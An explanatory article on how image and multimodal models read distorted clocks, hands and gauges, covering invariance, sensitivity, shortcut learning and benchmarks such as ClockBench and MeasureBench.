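# How vision models handle deformed and unusual shapes, and what this shows about abstraction

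## Shape changes, distribution shift and what learning an abstraction would mean

An image model is a computer program that takes a picture and returns an answer about it, such as the name of an object, the time on a clock or the number of legs on an animal. Engineers train it on a large collection of example pictures, often with the right answers attached, rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. These models do well on pictures that resemble the examples, but they can do badly when somebody stretches or bends a familiar object, photographs it from an odd angle or reduces it to an outline. Researchers use such pictures to test whether a model has learned what determines a clock reading or a leg count, or only what clocks and dogs usually look like, which is often enough to get the right answer on ordinary pictures.

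If a clock's dial and hands are bent, like the watches in Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, the clock looks very strange but still shows the same time. Fu, González and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on similar pictures in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*. Bending the clock is an answer-preserving change. It is also a deformation, meaning that it moves the parts of the object without removing any. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses a different kind of picture, such as a dog with a fifth leg added. The dog looks much like any other, but the right answer to "how many legs?" has gone from four to five, so adding the leg is an answer-changing change. A model whose answers never react to anything odd would get the clock right and the dog wrong.

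### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, with a few for each pixel. The same object produces very different grids depending on distance, angle and light, and different objects can produce similar grids. *Do rats see like we see?* (Rust, 2017) gives this as the reason object recognition is so hard for brains, and it is hard for programs too. Three designs for turning the grid into an answer matter here.

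A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, each a square of weights, say five by five. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is high where the pixels match the filter's pattern, perhaps a short vertical edge. The resulting grid of sums is the input to the next layer of filters, and successive layers draw on wider areas of the original picture. Between layers, pooling steps keep only the largest or the average value in each small neighbourhood, which makes exact position matter less. The last layer computes a score for each category, and the category with the highest score is the answer. Because the early layers cover only small areas, they detect local detail, and only later layers can respond to how distant parts are arranged.

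The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the picture into square patches instead. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It also includes one extra vector in the sequence that has no picture content of its own. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, so any two patches can exchange information from the first layer onward. After the final layer, a small classifier computes the answer from the extra vector.

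The model has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its examples, because its design contains so little about the two-dimensional layout of pictures. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories, their models were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training pictures, their models matched or beat the convolutional networks.

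A multimodal model joins an image model to a language model. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the usual parts as a vision encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process, and the language model itself. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in one such model, Gemma 3, divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. Averaging reduces these to a 16 by 16 grid, so the language model receives 256 "visual tokens", each covering an area of 56 by 56 pixels. The language model processes these tokens together with the question and answers in words, so its answer can depend on the picture, the question and anything it learned from text.

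Dual encoders such as CLIP, a related family of models, convert the picture and the text into vectors separately and then choose the caption that best fits the picture (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HumanVQA*). They have no language model to write answers.

### Training and distribution shift

Training runs a model on some examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To fine-tune a vision transformer for new categories, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace its last layer with a new one that has an output for each new category, then continue training.

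To test a trained model, engineers usually split their pictures at random before training and hold one part back as a test set. The test pictures are new to the model, but they come from the same source in the same proportions. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A distribution shift occurs when the test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures, and pictures outside the training range are called out-of-distribution. A bent clock is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on round ones. It is harder to tell whether this is true for a large commercial model, because outsiders rarely know what it was trained on.

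### A definition that an experiment can check

"Abstraction" is a vague word, so it helps to write down what a model that had one would do. Treat a picture $x$ as made from two ingredients, a state $s$ that fixes the right answer and an appearance $a$ that has no bearing on it. For the clock, $s$ is the time, and $a$ takes in the shape of the dial, the colour, the lighting and the thickness of the hands. Write $M(s,a)$ for the model's answer to the picture made from $s$ and $a$. The model has the abstraction if two things hold:

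- Invariance: $M(s,a) = M(s,a')$ for any two appearances $a$ and $a'$.
- Sensitivity: $M(s,a) \neq M(s',a)$ whenever $s$ and $s'$ call for different answers.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* using an "oracle", a judge (possibly a person) whose answer counts as correct. A change to a picture is a nuisance if the oracle's answer stays the same, and semantic if the answer changes. The distinction depends on the question, so the dog's fifth leg belongs to the appearance when the question is "what animal is this?" and to the state when it is "how many legs?"

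Neither condition is much use alone. A model that answers "10:10" for every clock is perfectly invariant, because no bend, shadow or movement of the hands changes its answer. The model Qwen2 did nearly this on six sample clocks shown in a table in *Lost in Time* (2025), a study of clock and calendar reading. It answered "10:10" for five of them, and none of the six showed that time. Fu and colleagues point out that clock pictures on the web are heavily skewed towards 10:10. At the other extreme, a program that gave a different answer for every distinct grid of pixels would be perfectly sensitive, but a speck of dust would change its reading. Vision scientists call these two conditions tolerance and selectivity, and *Temporal Contiguity Training Influences Behavioral and Neural Measures of Viewpoint Tolerance* describes a trade-off between them in human vision.

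A model that reads every clock exactly one hour late satisfies both conditions, so the definition must also require correct answers on ordinary pictures. If a model reads a plain dial correctly and is invariant to bending, it also reads the bent dial correctly. But this reasoning covers only states that appear in ordinary pictures. A plain dial can show any time of day, whereas ordinary photographs contain practically no five-legged dogs, so sensitivity needs a separate test in the dog's case.

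Networks can be too sensitive to changes that don't affect an image's category and also too insensitive to changes that do. Jacobsen and colleagues showed the second failure with a network that discards no information, so that they could run it backwards from output to picture. Its output consists of 1,000 numbers that decide the category and a large remainder that the classifier never uses. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked to a person like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the category scores of the first. A search on a conventional network, ResNet-152, found the same weakness.

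Fixing one fault can also worsen the other. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that defences which keep a network's answer the same under small meaningless changes made it less accurate on small changes that do alter the correct answer. A score that covers only one kind of change can therefore rise while the model gets worse on the other. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes a stricter test for language tasks. It groups each example with close variants and gives credit only if the model is right on all of them. The 10:10 model scores zero on any group that contains two different times.

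### Shortcuts, and why ordinary tests miss them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training images but does not determine it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) introduced this sense of the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and illustrated it with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to classify by position.

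At least three rules would have solved the original problem: classify by outline, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures favoured the outline. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as "intended" depends on the observer. Saying that a model failed to abstract therefore presupposes a particular task, which the examples may never have specified. The model's design can partly determine which rule it learns. They note that a convolutional network could not easily have used location.

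In the notation above, a shortcut is a part of the appearance that happened to correlate with the state. If the correlation is perfect, a rule based on the shortcut and a rule based on the state give the same answer on every training picture and every test picture from the same source. Distinguishing the two rules takes a picture on which they give different answers. In practice the correlation is imperfect, since some cows do stand on beaches, but using the shortcut then lowers a model's accuracy by only a point or two, which looks like ordinary error.

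Geirhos and colleagues collect real cases of networks failing when conditions change. Networks that recognised cows on grass missed them elsewhere. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because hospitals differ in how common the disease is.

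Multimodal models can also take shortcuts through language priors, which are expectations a model has from training before it examines the image, such as that dogs have four legs. *PragMatch* (2026) cites work by Chi and colleagues in which multimodal models answered questions about diagrams at above-chance rates even when the diagrams were removed.

The same ambiguity occurs within single puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve small grid puzzles and state the rule they had used. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4, working from a text version of the grid, instead listed the least frequent colour codes in numerical order and took the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the correct output.

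### What a fair test needs

If a model cannot read an ordinary clock, its failure on a bent one cannot be attributed to the bend. A fair test therefore starts with an unaltered image the model reads correctly and compares its performance with and without the bend, ideally on the same clock showing the same time.

The change must also be one that people can handle. This follows from the definition, because a dial so crumpled that nobody can read it no longer has a clear right answer, which means the change has damaged the state as well as the appearance. Researchers often assume this condition holds. Fu and colleagues write that a person would read their clocks without difficulty, but they report no test on people. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers introducing benchmarks of questions about pictures and found no human score in 52 of them.

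How many models outperform people also depends on how the people are tested. In Kang and colleagues' own experiment, with 153 participants and 960 picture-question pairs, people were 67% accurate when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and learned the question afterwards. They were 81% accurate when they had the question first and unlimited time. Thirteen of 20 models beat 67%, but only six beat 81%. Kang and colleagues recommend using the untimed condition as the standard and giving people and models the same items, answer options and scoring. *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models combine local cues into a whole, includes a small matched comparison. On the same 60 items, two people averaged 67% and three multimodal models scored between 18% and 30%.

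*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) adds that people and models can face different constraints even when shown the same pictures. A classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels, and calling a pattern of black and white bars a "crossword puzzle" seems less bizarre once people have to choose from the same list.

Bending a dial may also thin its lines, crowd its numerals or move the hands to angles they never take on a round face, and any of these changes could cause the model's error. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows how carefully varying the images can reveal what a model depends on. The researchers fine-tuned a convolutional network to tell whether a drawing of straight lines contained a closed outline. It scored 99.95% on the ordinary test, against 88%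 for people. With no further training, it still did well when the outlines had more sides or when the distracting lines around them were removed. But its accuracy fell to roughly chance when the lines changed colour or width, although neither affects whether an outline is closed.

They also trained a restricted network that could use only windows of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to take in a whole outline, and it still reached almost 90%. The distracting lines were all long, so a short line with a loose end had to belong to an open figure. Yet the original network could handle drawings in which that clue was unreliable, so it must have relied at least partly on something else. Failure on a single variant would have revealed a problem but not its cause.

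Geirhos and colleagues also require that a good out-of-distribution test be hard for most current models. This is sensible for anyone with limited time who wants to improve models, but it means that published tests are not a random sample of possible changes to a picture, so a tally of them will overstate how often models fail.

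## Clocks with bent dials and altered hands

Reading a clock in a picture requires finding the hands, telling the hour hand from the minute hand, judging where each one points and combining the results into a time. Mistakes at different steps produce different errors. Confusing the two hands usually puts the reading off by hours, while misjudging the minute hand by one mark puts it off by a minute. Clocks are therefore a good way to test whether a model that reads ordinary clocks has learned these steps or only what clocks look like at various times, a question Fu and colleagues asked in May 2025.

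### The 10:10 problem

In early 2025 most multimodal models could not read even ordinary clocks. *Lost in Time* reports tests of seven such models on 62 clock images. The best model gave exactly the right time for 22.6% of the images, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Fu and colleagues suspected that the training data was to blame, because too many of its clocks show 10:10. Advertisers almost always set watches to that time, and image generators tend to draw it too. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image generators for three identical clocks. When the prompt specified no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When it specified 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, the 20 current models in the group got all three clocks right in only 34% of the images.

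To test their suspicion, Fu and colleagues drew synthetic clocks showing all 43,200 times from 1:00:00 to 12:59:59. They fine-tuned a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on some of these images and compared its answers on 150 random times before and after. Before fine-tuning, the answers were scattered and mostly far from the correct times. Afterwards they were close, with a few errors remaining. The researchers took this as strong evidence that GPT-4o had lacked examples, and so large a change from training alone is hard to explain otherwise. But the result doesn't show what the model learned from the examples.

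GPT-4.1, then one of OpenAI's latest models, could read the synthetic clocks without fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues think this was probably because OpenAI had put more clocks into its training data. Its ability to read the clocks made it a suitable model for the harder question.

### Three sets of clocks

The researchers tested GPT-4.1 on three kinds of clock, with 150 random times for each. The first was the ordinary synthetic clock. The second had a dial bent out of shape in the manner of Dalí. The third had a normal dial but thinner hands ending in arrowheads. They then fine-tuned the model on 300 further samples from each set and repeated the test. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors whether the reading was early or late.

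| Clock | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 232 s (4 min) | 34 s | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 1,381 s (23 min) | 784 s (13 min) | 43% |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 3,727 s (62 min) | 2,894 s (48 min) | 22% |

A model that guessed at random, or that answered 10:10 every time, would be off by about three hours (10,800 seconds) on average, since that is the average gap between two random times on a 12-hour dial, counting the shorter way round. GPT-4.1 did much better than this even on its worst set.

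Thin hands with arrowheads produced an average error nearly three times as large as bent dials did, although a bent dial looks far stranger and Fu and colleagues expected it to cause larger errors. Two small calculations help to explain the difference.

### What stretching does to the angles

Take a round dial and stretch it to twice its width, leaving its height alone. At ten minutes past the hour, the minute hand points at the numeral 2, which is 60 degrees clockwise from the top. If the hand is one unit long, its tip lies 0.866 units to the right of the centre and 0.5 units above it. Stretching doubles the first distance to 1.732 and leaves the second as it was, and the hand now stands at about 74 degrees. In general, a stretch by a factor $k$ turns an angle $\theta$ into a new angle $\theta'$, where

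$$\tan\theta' = k\tan\theta.$$

Each minute takes up six degrees on a round dial, so a program that divided the hand's angle of 74 degrees by six would output 12.3 minutes. But the numeral 2 has also moved to 74 degrees, so the hand still points at it, and a program that located the hand among the numerals would output 10.

Stretching causes larger errors through the hour hand than through the minute hand, because a whole hour takes up only 30 degrees. At 1:40, stretching turns the hour hand from 50 degrees to 67, past the 60-degree position where a round dial has its 2. The minute hand moves from 240 to 254 degrees, which adds only about two minutes. The raw-angle program would output 2:42, about an hour late. If it always took the hour from the last 30-degree position the hour hand had passed, it would get the hour wrong 37% of the time over all times of day, and its average error would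 be about 23 minutes.

GPT-4.1's average error on the distorted dials was also 23 minutes. The agreement is partly luck, since Fu and colleagues do not say how much they distorted the dials, and a Dalí clock is not simply stretched. Still, a model that judges directions fairly well but fails to allow for the bend would be expected to make errors of about this size, so they do not imply that the model cannot read the clock at all.

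Stretching a clock can also make it hard to tell which hand is which. At 3:00 the hour hand is horizontal and the minute hand is vertical, so doubling the clock's width doubles the length of the hour hand but doesn't change the minute hand. An hour hand that was 60% as long as the minute hand becomes 20% longer than it. A careful person can still tell them apart because the minute hand ends closer to the rim, but anyone who looks for the shorter hand will mistake the minute hand for the hour hand. The researchers found that GPT-4.1 mixed up the hands on some distorted clocks, though on fewer than in the set with altered hands.

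### What happens when the hands change places

At 2:30 the hour hand is halfway between 2 and 3, at 75 degrees, and the minute hand points at the 6. A model that swaps the two hands reads the hour as 6 and the minutes as 12.5, since each minute is 6 degrees. It therefore gives a time of about 6:12, an error of 13,350 seconds. One such mistake adds as much to the total error as 57 ordinary clocks read with GPT-4.1's usual error.

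In the picture, the supposed hour hand points exactly at the 6, but at 6:12 a real hour hand would be about six degrees past it. This mismatch is a clue that something is wrong, but it would be of little use to GPT-4.1, which typically misplaced a hand on these clocks by roughly six degrees even when it knew which hand was which.

Fu and colleagues sorted GPT-4.1's readings of the altered hands by whether the model had mixed up the hands' functions. They found this confusion in 45 images and not in 99 others, and left out six whose errors they could not explain. The mean absolute error was 10,089 seconds (about 2.8 hours) on the 45 images, hardly better than guessing, and 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) on the other 99. Multiplying each mean by its number of images shows that the 45 account for about 84% of the total error across the 144 classified images. The overall average of 62 minutes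 is therefore misleading, because GPT-4.1 was moderately accurate on two thirds of the clocks and far off on most of the others.

The errors for each hand also suggest that the model swapped the hour and minute hands. On the 45 confused images, it misplaced the hour hand by 84 degrees on average and the minute hand by 81. At a random time these two hands are 90 degrees apart on average, so swapping them would produce errors of about this size. The second hand was off by only 25 degrees.

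On the ordinary clocks, GPT-4.1 never swapped the hands in 150 images. The researchers conclude that it relied too heavily on thickness to tell the hands apart. If so, thickness was a shortcut, since the thicker hand is usually the hour hand but telling the time doesn't depend on thickness. However, thickness cannot have been the model's only cue. Guessing at random would have swapped the hands on half the altered clocks, and GPT-4.1 swapped them on 31% of the classified images. It probably also used length.

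The researchers changed the width of the hands and added arrowheads at the same time, which leaves a gap in the argument. The arrowheads might have caused some of the confusion by adding bulk near the tip, which could make the ends of the hands harder to compare. Testing thin hands without arrowheads, and hands of the usual width with them, would have separated the two effects.

Work on other models supports the point that hand style matters. The University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars*, an announcement of the *Lost in Time* study, reports that models made more mistakes on clocks with stylised hands. They did no better when the clocks had no second hand, so the presence of a third hand was not their main difficulty.

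The most direct evidence on how models tell hands apart comes from *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, in which the blogger synthsentience (2026) informally tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. With both hands drawn long and thin, each model read 29 of 50 clocks correctly. Opus 4.7 read 3:00 as 12:15 in all five attempts, which is the time you get by swapping the hands. The blogger then made the hour hand red and somewhat wider, made the minute hand blue, and explained the colours in the prompt. Sonnet's score rose to 43 and Opus's to 38, and swaps almost disappeared. These models were later than GPT-4.1, read simpler clocks, and had help from the prompt that GPT-4.1 did not. But the results show that a model that confuses the hands can still be able to read them when they are clearly distinguished.

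### Reading one hand at a time

Swaps explain only part of GPT-4.1's difficulty with altered clocks. On the other 99 altered clocks, its mean absolute error was 882 seconds, nearly four times its error of 232 seconds on ordinary clocks.

Fu and colleagues tested whether thin hands with arrowheads are simply harder for a model to see. They made two sets of 60 images that contained only an hour hand, pointing at each of the 60 minute marks in turn. One set used the normal hand and the other the altered one, and GPT-4.1 was asked which mark the hand pointed to. Its average error was 6.5 degrees with the normal hand and 8.1 with the altered hand, a difference of about a quarter of a minute mark. The researchers considered this too small to explain the much worse readings of whole clocks. They concluded that when one part of a picture confuses a model, it can also do worse on other parts, even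 ones it would otherwise handle easily.

Their figures allow another explanation, which starts with whole-hour mistakes. They seem to have scored the hour as a whole number, because each hour-hand average they report, multiplied by the number of clocks, comes to a whole number of hours, allowing for rounding. On the 99 altered clocks without a swap, the average hour error was 7.3 degrees, which is what 24 readings each one hour out would give if the other 75 had the right hour. Those 24 mistakes alone would produce a mean error of 873 seconds, almost all of the 882. On the 150 ordinary clocks the average was 2.4 degrees, equivalent to 12 readings an hour out. Wrong hours were therefore about three times as common on the altered clocks, and the minute hand contributed very little to the error in seconds.

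A small error in judging the hour hand's position can make the answer wrong by a whole hour. At 5:50 the hour hand has covered five sixths of the way from 5 to 6, and a reader who places it five degrees too far forward, at the 6, may answer 6:50. People avoid this by looking at the minute hand. If it points to 50 minutes, the hour must be nearly over, so an hour hand close to the 6 means that the time is still before 6:00.

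GPT-4.1 seems to have had some help from the rest of the clock in reading the hour hand, but only on familiar clocks. Its average error for the hour hand was 6.5 degrees when the normal hand appeared alone and 2.4 degrees when it appeared in a complete ordinary clock. With the altered hands, the error was 8.1 degrees alone and 7.3 degrees in a complete clock, even leaving out the swaps. On this reading, the altered hands took away an advantage that the model normally got from seeing the hands together, rather than spreading confusion from one hand to another. The comparison is rough, as the single-hand test had only 60 images per set and used a different question. It also doesn't show where the advantage came from. GPT-4.1 may have used the minute hand to settle the hour, as people do, or matched the whole arrangement of hands to similar clocks in its training data.

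Undetected swaps may also have made the results on the 99 images look worse. At 2:15 the hands are close together, at 67.5 and 90 degrees, and swapping them gives about 3:11. In a table of answers, this looks much like an ordinary mistake about the hour.

The later tests on Claude are relevant to both explanations. Colouring the hands removed the swaps, but synthsentience found that both models still tended to read 7:45 as 8:45 and 11:40 as 12:40. In every such case the hour hand was more than two thirds of the way to the next numeral, and the models named the nearest numeral instead of the last one the hand had passed. They could explain the correct rule when asked. Adding the rule to the prompt fixed several of these errors, but it also made both models read 1:15 as 12:15 in all five attempts, and the total score hardly changed. GPT-4.1's wrong hours may have had the same cause. If so,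 the researchers oversimplified when they described all its errors on ordinary clocks as misjudged directions.

The same blogger found that the shape of a hand greatly affected the model's readings even when it was the only hand shown. All of the readings were within 15 degrees when the hour hand was drawn long and thin like a minute hand, but only 42% were that close when the minute hand was drawn short and thick like an hour hand. In another test, a line pointed at letters arranged in a half circle. Opus 4.7 chose the right letter in all 185 trials when the line reached the letters, and in about half when it stopped short. So thinness alone is not much of an obstacle, at least for these models, but a gap between the tip and the scale is a serious one. Fu and colleagues used only the hour hand in their single-hand control. Its short length may have made both versions hard to read, hiding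 a difference that longer hands would have revealed.

### What fine-tuning did and did not fix

Fine-tuning reduced the error on all three kinds of clock, but it helped most where GPT-4.1 was already good. On the 45 images with swapped hands, the mean error fell only from 10,089 to 7,937 seconds. The average error for the second hand fell from 25 to 8 degrees, but the hour and minute hands were still off by 67 and 59 degrees. The model evidently gained some accuracy from the extra examples but did not learn to tell the hour and minute hands apart reliably. These 45 images accounted for 86% of the total error after fine-tuning, slightly more than before.

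On the 99 images without a swap, the error fell by 32.5%, from 882 to 596 seconds. Readings of the hour and second hands improved, but the error for the minute hand rose slightly, from 5.8 to 6.7 degrees. Fu and colleagues see this as a second limit on fine-tuning, which they think works less well when several things in a picture interfere with one another.

They also say that the model struggled to transfer what it had learned to other types of clock. But a test of transfer needs types of clock that were not in the training set, and their description of that set, with 300 samples from each of the datasets, implies that it included bent dials and altered hands. If it did, the altered clocks were no longer out-of-distribution in the second test, and the result would show that 300 examples were too few to teach GPT-4.1 the new hands, which is a weaker finding than a failure to generalise from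 ordinary clocks.

*IEEE Internet Computing* later published a version of the study, *Have Multimodal Large Language Models Really Learned to Tell the Time* by Fu, González and colleagues (2025), which seems closer to a test of transfer. According to Stanford HAI, models fine-tuned on 5,000 synthetic clocks improved on familiar styles, but the improvement did not carry over to real photographs or to clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. An article on the technology site 3L3C, *Why AI Still Struggles to Read an Analog Clock*, reports that four models, which it does not name, all did badly before fine-tuning. If this is right, the central finding no longer depends on GPT-4.1 alone.

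Stanford HAI infers that the trouble lies less in the training data than in how models combine visual cues. IPTC (2026), the telecommunications research centre in Madrid where some of the researchers work, also presents the study as evidence that larger models and more data do not necessarily bring deeper understanding. The experiments do not support conclusions this strong. Five thousand images in one style may cover every time of day without showing which features of a clock can vary, so a shortage of varied data would also produce poor results on other styles. One could separate the two explanations by training on more and more clock styles and checking whether the error falls on a style kept out of training.

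A small model can learn a good deal about clocks from a modest number of varied pictures. *Time Wizard*, a model with 450 million parameters, was fine-tuned for 142 seconds on 2,796 clock photographs. It then read 59% of 200 new photographs to within a minute. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so the score doesn't measure how well the model reads bent dials.

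### Had GPT-4.1 memorised its clocks?

Fine-tuning on 300 ordinary clocks taught GPT-4.1 something that applied to times not shown in those images. The 300 clocks covered at most 0.7% of the 43,200 possible times, and a random test of 150 times would share about one with them, yet the model's average error on the test fell to 34 seconds. Its readings of the altered clocks also remained far better than guesses as long as it did not mix up the hands. Fu and colleagues conclude from the jump in error on the altered clocks that the model had memorised patterns in its training data and had not learned to tell the time. Their results do not fit that conclusion if memorising means storing individual clocks with their times.

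The evidence better supports a narrower version of the conclusion. GPT-4.1 could follow changes in the time when the clock's style stayed the same, but changing the style of the hands, which doesn't affect the time, altered many of its answers. In the terms introduced earlier, it had considerable sensitivity but too little invariance. Most of the error came from mixing up which hand was which. A person who learned to read clocks on which the hour hand was always the fat one might make the same mistake on a clock with thin hands, but would probably need only one correction.

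The researchers tested only the model, so their results don't show how often people swap the hands. On ClockBench, a later test with 180 clock designs, people read 90.1% of the valid clocks correctly, according to Stanford HAI. When they were wrong, their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for the models, so people evidently don't swap the hands very often. The thin hands therefore probably wouldn't have caused human errors averaging anything close to 62 minutes, but finding the actual figure would require testing people on the same 150 images.

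Fu and colleagues expected companies to have models reading clocks reliably before long. They thought that, for such a simple task, building a dataset and fine-tuning on it was still the easiest fix. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that by September 2026 the best score on ClockBench had risen from 13.3% to 66.7% in a year. Fu and colleagues worried more about tasks whose training pictures are harder to produce than pictures of clocks.

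## Tests on varied clocks and gauges since 2025

Fu and colleagues studied how one model handled two unusual styles of clock. Other researchers have since tested dozens of models on much more varied dials, including pressure gauges and ammeters (meters for electric current). This variety makes it harder to trace a mistake to one feature of the dial, but it gives a better idea of whether a model can read dials in general.

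*Lost in Time*, by Saxena and colleagues, was an early, small test with clocks in six styles and questions about calendars. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI's o1 got 80% of the calendar questions right but read only 5% of the clocks correctly. To read a clock, a model has to work out the time from the angles of the hands, while a calendar's numbers are printed on it.

### ClockBench

Alek Safar launched a larger test, ClockBench, in September 2025. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes 36 face designs, which mix Roman and Arabic numerals, different orientations, mirrored layouts and colourful backgrounds. Safar made five clocks in each design, 180 in all. Most are private, to keep them out of training data, and a small sample is public.

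The ClockBench site lists four questions for each clock. The model first has to decide whether the clock shows a possible time and, if it does, report the time and any date on the face. It must then add or subtract an amount of time, turn one hand by a given angle, and convert the time from New York to other time zones. Models that read the time correctly almost always got the other three questions right, so their difficulty was mainly in reading the clock rather than in the arithmetic.

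At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 11 models, reading 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%. On 61.7% of the clocks, no model gave the correct time. When people made a mistake, they were usually only a few minutes off, but their mean error was 47 minutes, so a few of their mistakes must have been very large.

Safar also published the models' accuracy by dial feature. Accuracy was only 3.2% on clocks with Roman numerals, although the numerals don't affect where the hands point. It was highest, at 23.6%, on clocks with only an hour hand, but Safar accepted larger errors on those. These figures are hard to interpret because the designs combine several features, so a face with Roman numerals may be unusual in other ways too.

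Scores have risen a lot since then. Stanford HAI reports a score of 50.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Illingworth reports that by September the leaderboard had 36 models and GPT-5.6 Sol was at the top with 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people. Newer models may already do better.

The rise from 13.3% to 66.7% slightly overstates the improvement, because the scoring seems to have changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% at launch but is listed at 18.9% in Stanford HAI's chart. The launch scores match whole numbers of clocks out of 143, the number left after excluding the 37 that show impossible times. The later scores match whole numbers out of 180. On the later scale, the best score rose from about 19% to 67% in a year. The scoring change may also explain why the human score rose.

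Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 15%, and GPT-5.4 scored more than three times as high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9%, although it led Arena's vote-based chatbot rankings in the same month. Extra reasoning has not reliably helped. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in the version that reasons at length before answering.

Indirect evidence also suggests that strong models still struggle with less common times. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks at requested times. They checked the drawings with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, chosen for their ClockBench results, and with ItsAboutTime, a small convolutional network that only reads clocks. They counted a reading as a match if both hands were within six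 degrees of the requested time.

| Reader | Quarter-hour times | Times like 4:37 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| ItsAboutTime | 77.7% | 77.6% |

None of the readers knew which time the generator was supposed to draw, so ItsAboutTime is very unlikely to have matched it in three out of four cases by luck. The generator must have drawn other times about as well as quarter hours, and the two general models must have misread many of them. Some of these errors may have been only a minute or two, but the models' average error per hand also grew, from 22 to 29 degrees for GPT-5.6 and from 24 to 34 for Claude. A bias towards round times would produce this pattern, since it would improve readings of quarter hours and worsen readings of other times.

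### Gauges and meters

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on other instruments in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, using a test called MeasureBench. It has 1,272 photographs of 26 types of instrument and 1,170 synthetic pictures. The instruments have dials, digital displays, straight scales like a ruler's, or a combination of these. Every picture has a range of acceptable readings, and ten annotators labelled and checked the photographs.

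Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the best of 18 models, scoring 30.2% on the photographs and 26.3% on the synthetic pictures. It gave the right unit for 96% of the photographs but the right number for only 31%. It did much better on digital displays (80%) than on dials (32%) or straight scales (22%). The researchers call the task effortless for people but give no human score, so the size of the gap between people and models is unknown.

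The models usually followed the right procedure. They named the instrument, worked out the spacing of the marks and looked for the pointer, but then placed the pointer one small mark too far left or right, or miscounted the marks. On an electricity meter with five small dials, three models described the procedure correctly and then misread almost every pointer. Step-by-step instructions raised Gemini's score by only 1.6 points and GPT-5's by 0.1. Lin and colleagues conclude that the problem is fine visual detail rather than missing knowledge of the procedure, and the results support this conclusion well.

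Some of these errors may occur because many pointers stop short of the marks. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with such gaps when the blogger synthsentience tested it on lines and letters, but that was an informal test of one model on simple drawings. Nobody has yet shown that the gaps cause mistakes on real gauges. Showing this would require photographs of the same gauge with pointers of different lengths.

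Some correct answers were also partly luck. Gemini read a measuring cylinder correctly because two mistakes cancelled out, and GPT-5 Mini more or less guessed the right current on an ammeter that GPT-5 misread. A score based on final answers counts both answers as correct.

### Answering 10:10

MeasureBench also measured how often models answered 10:10, the time in most watch advertisements. Lin and colleagues left out photographs of clocks showing 10:10 and chose the times of the synthetic clocks at random, so 10:10 was almost always wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave it for 73% of the clock photographs and 51% of the synthetic clocks, and GPT-5 for 20% and 6%. Most models gave it more often for photographs, perhaps because those look more like the advertisements.

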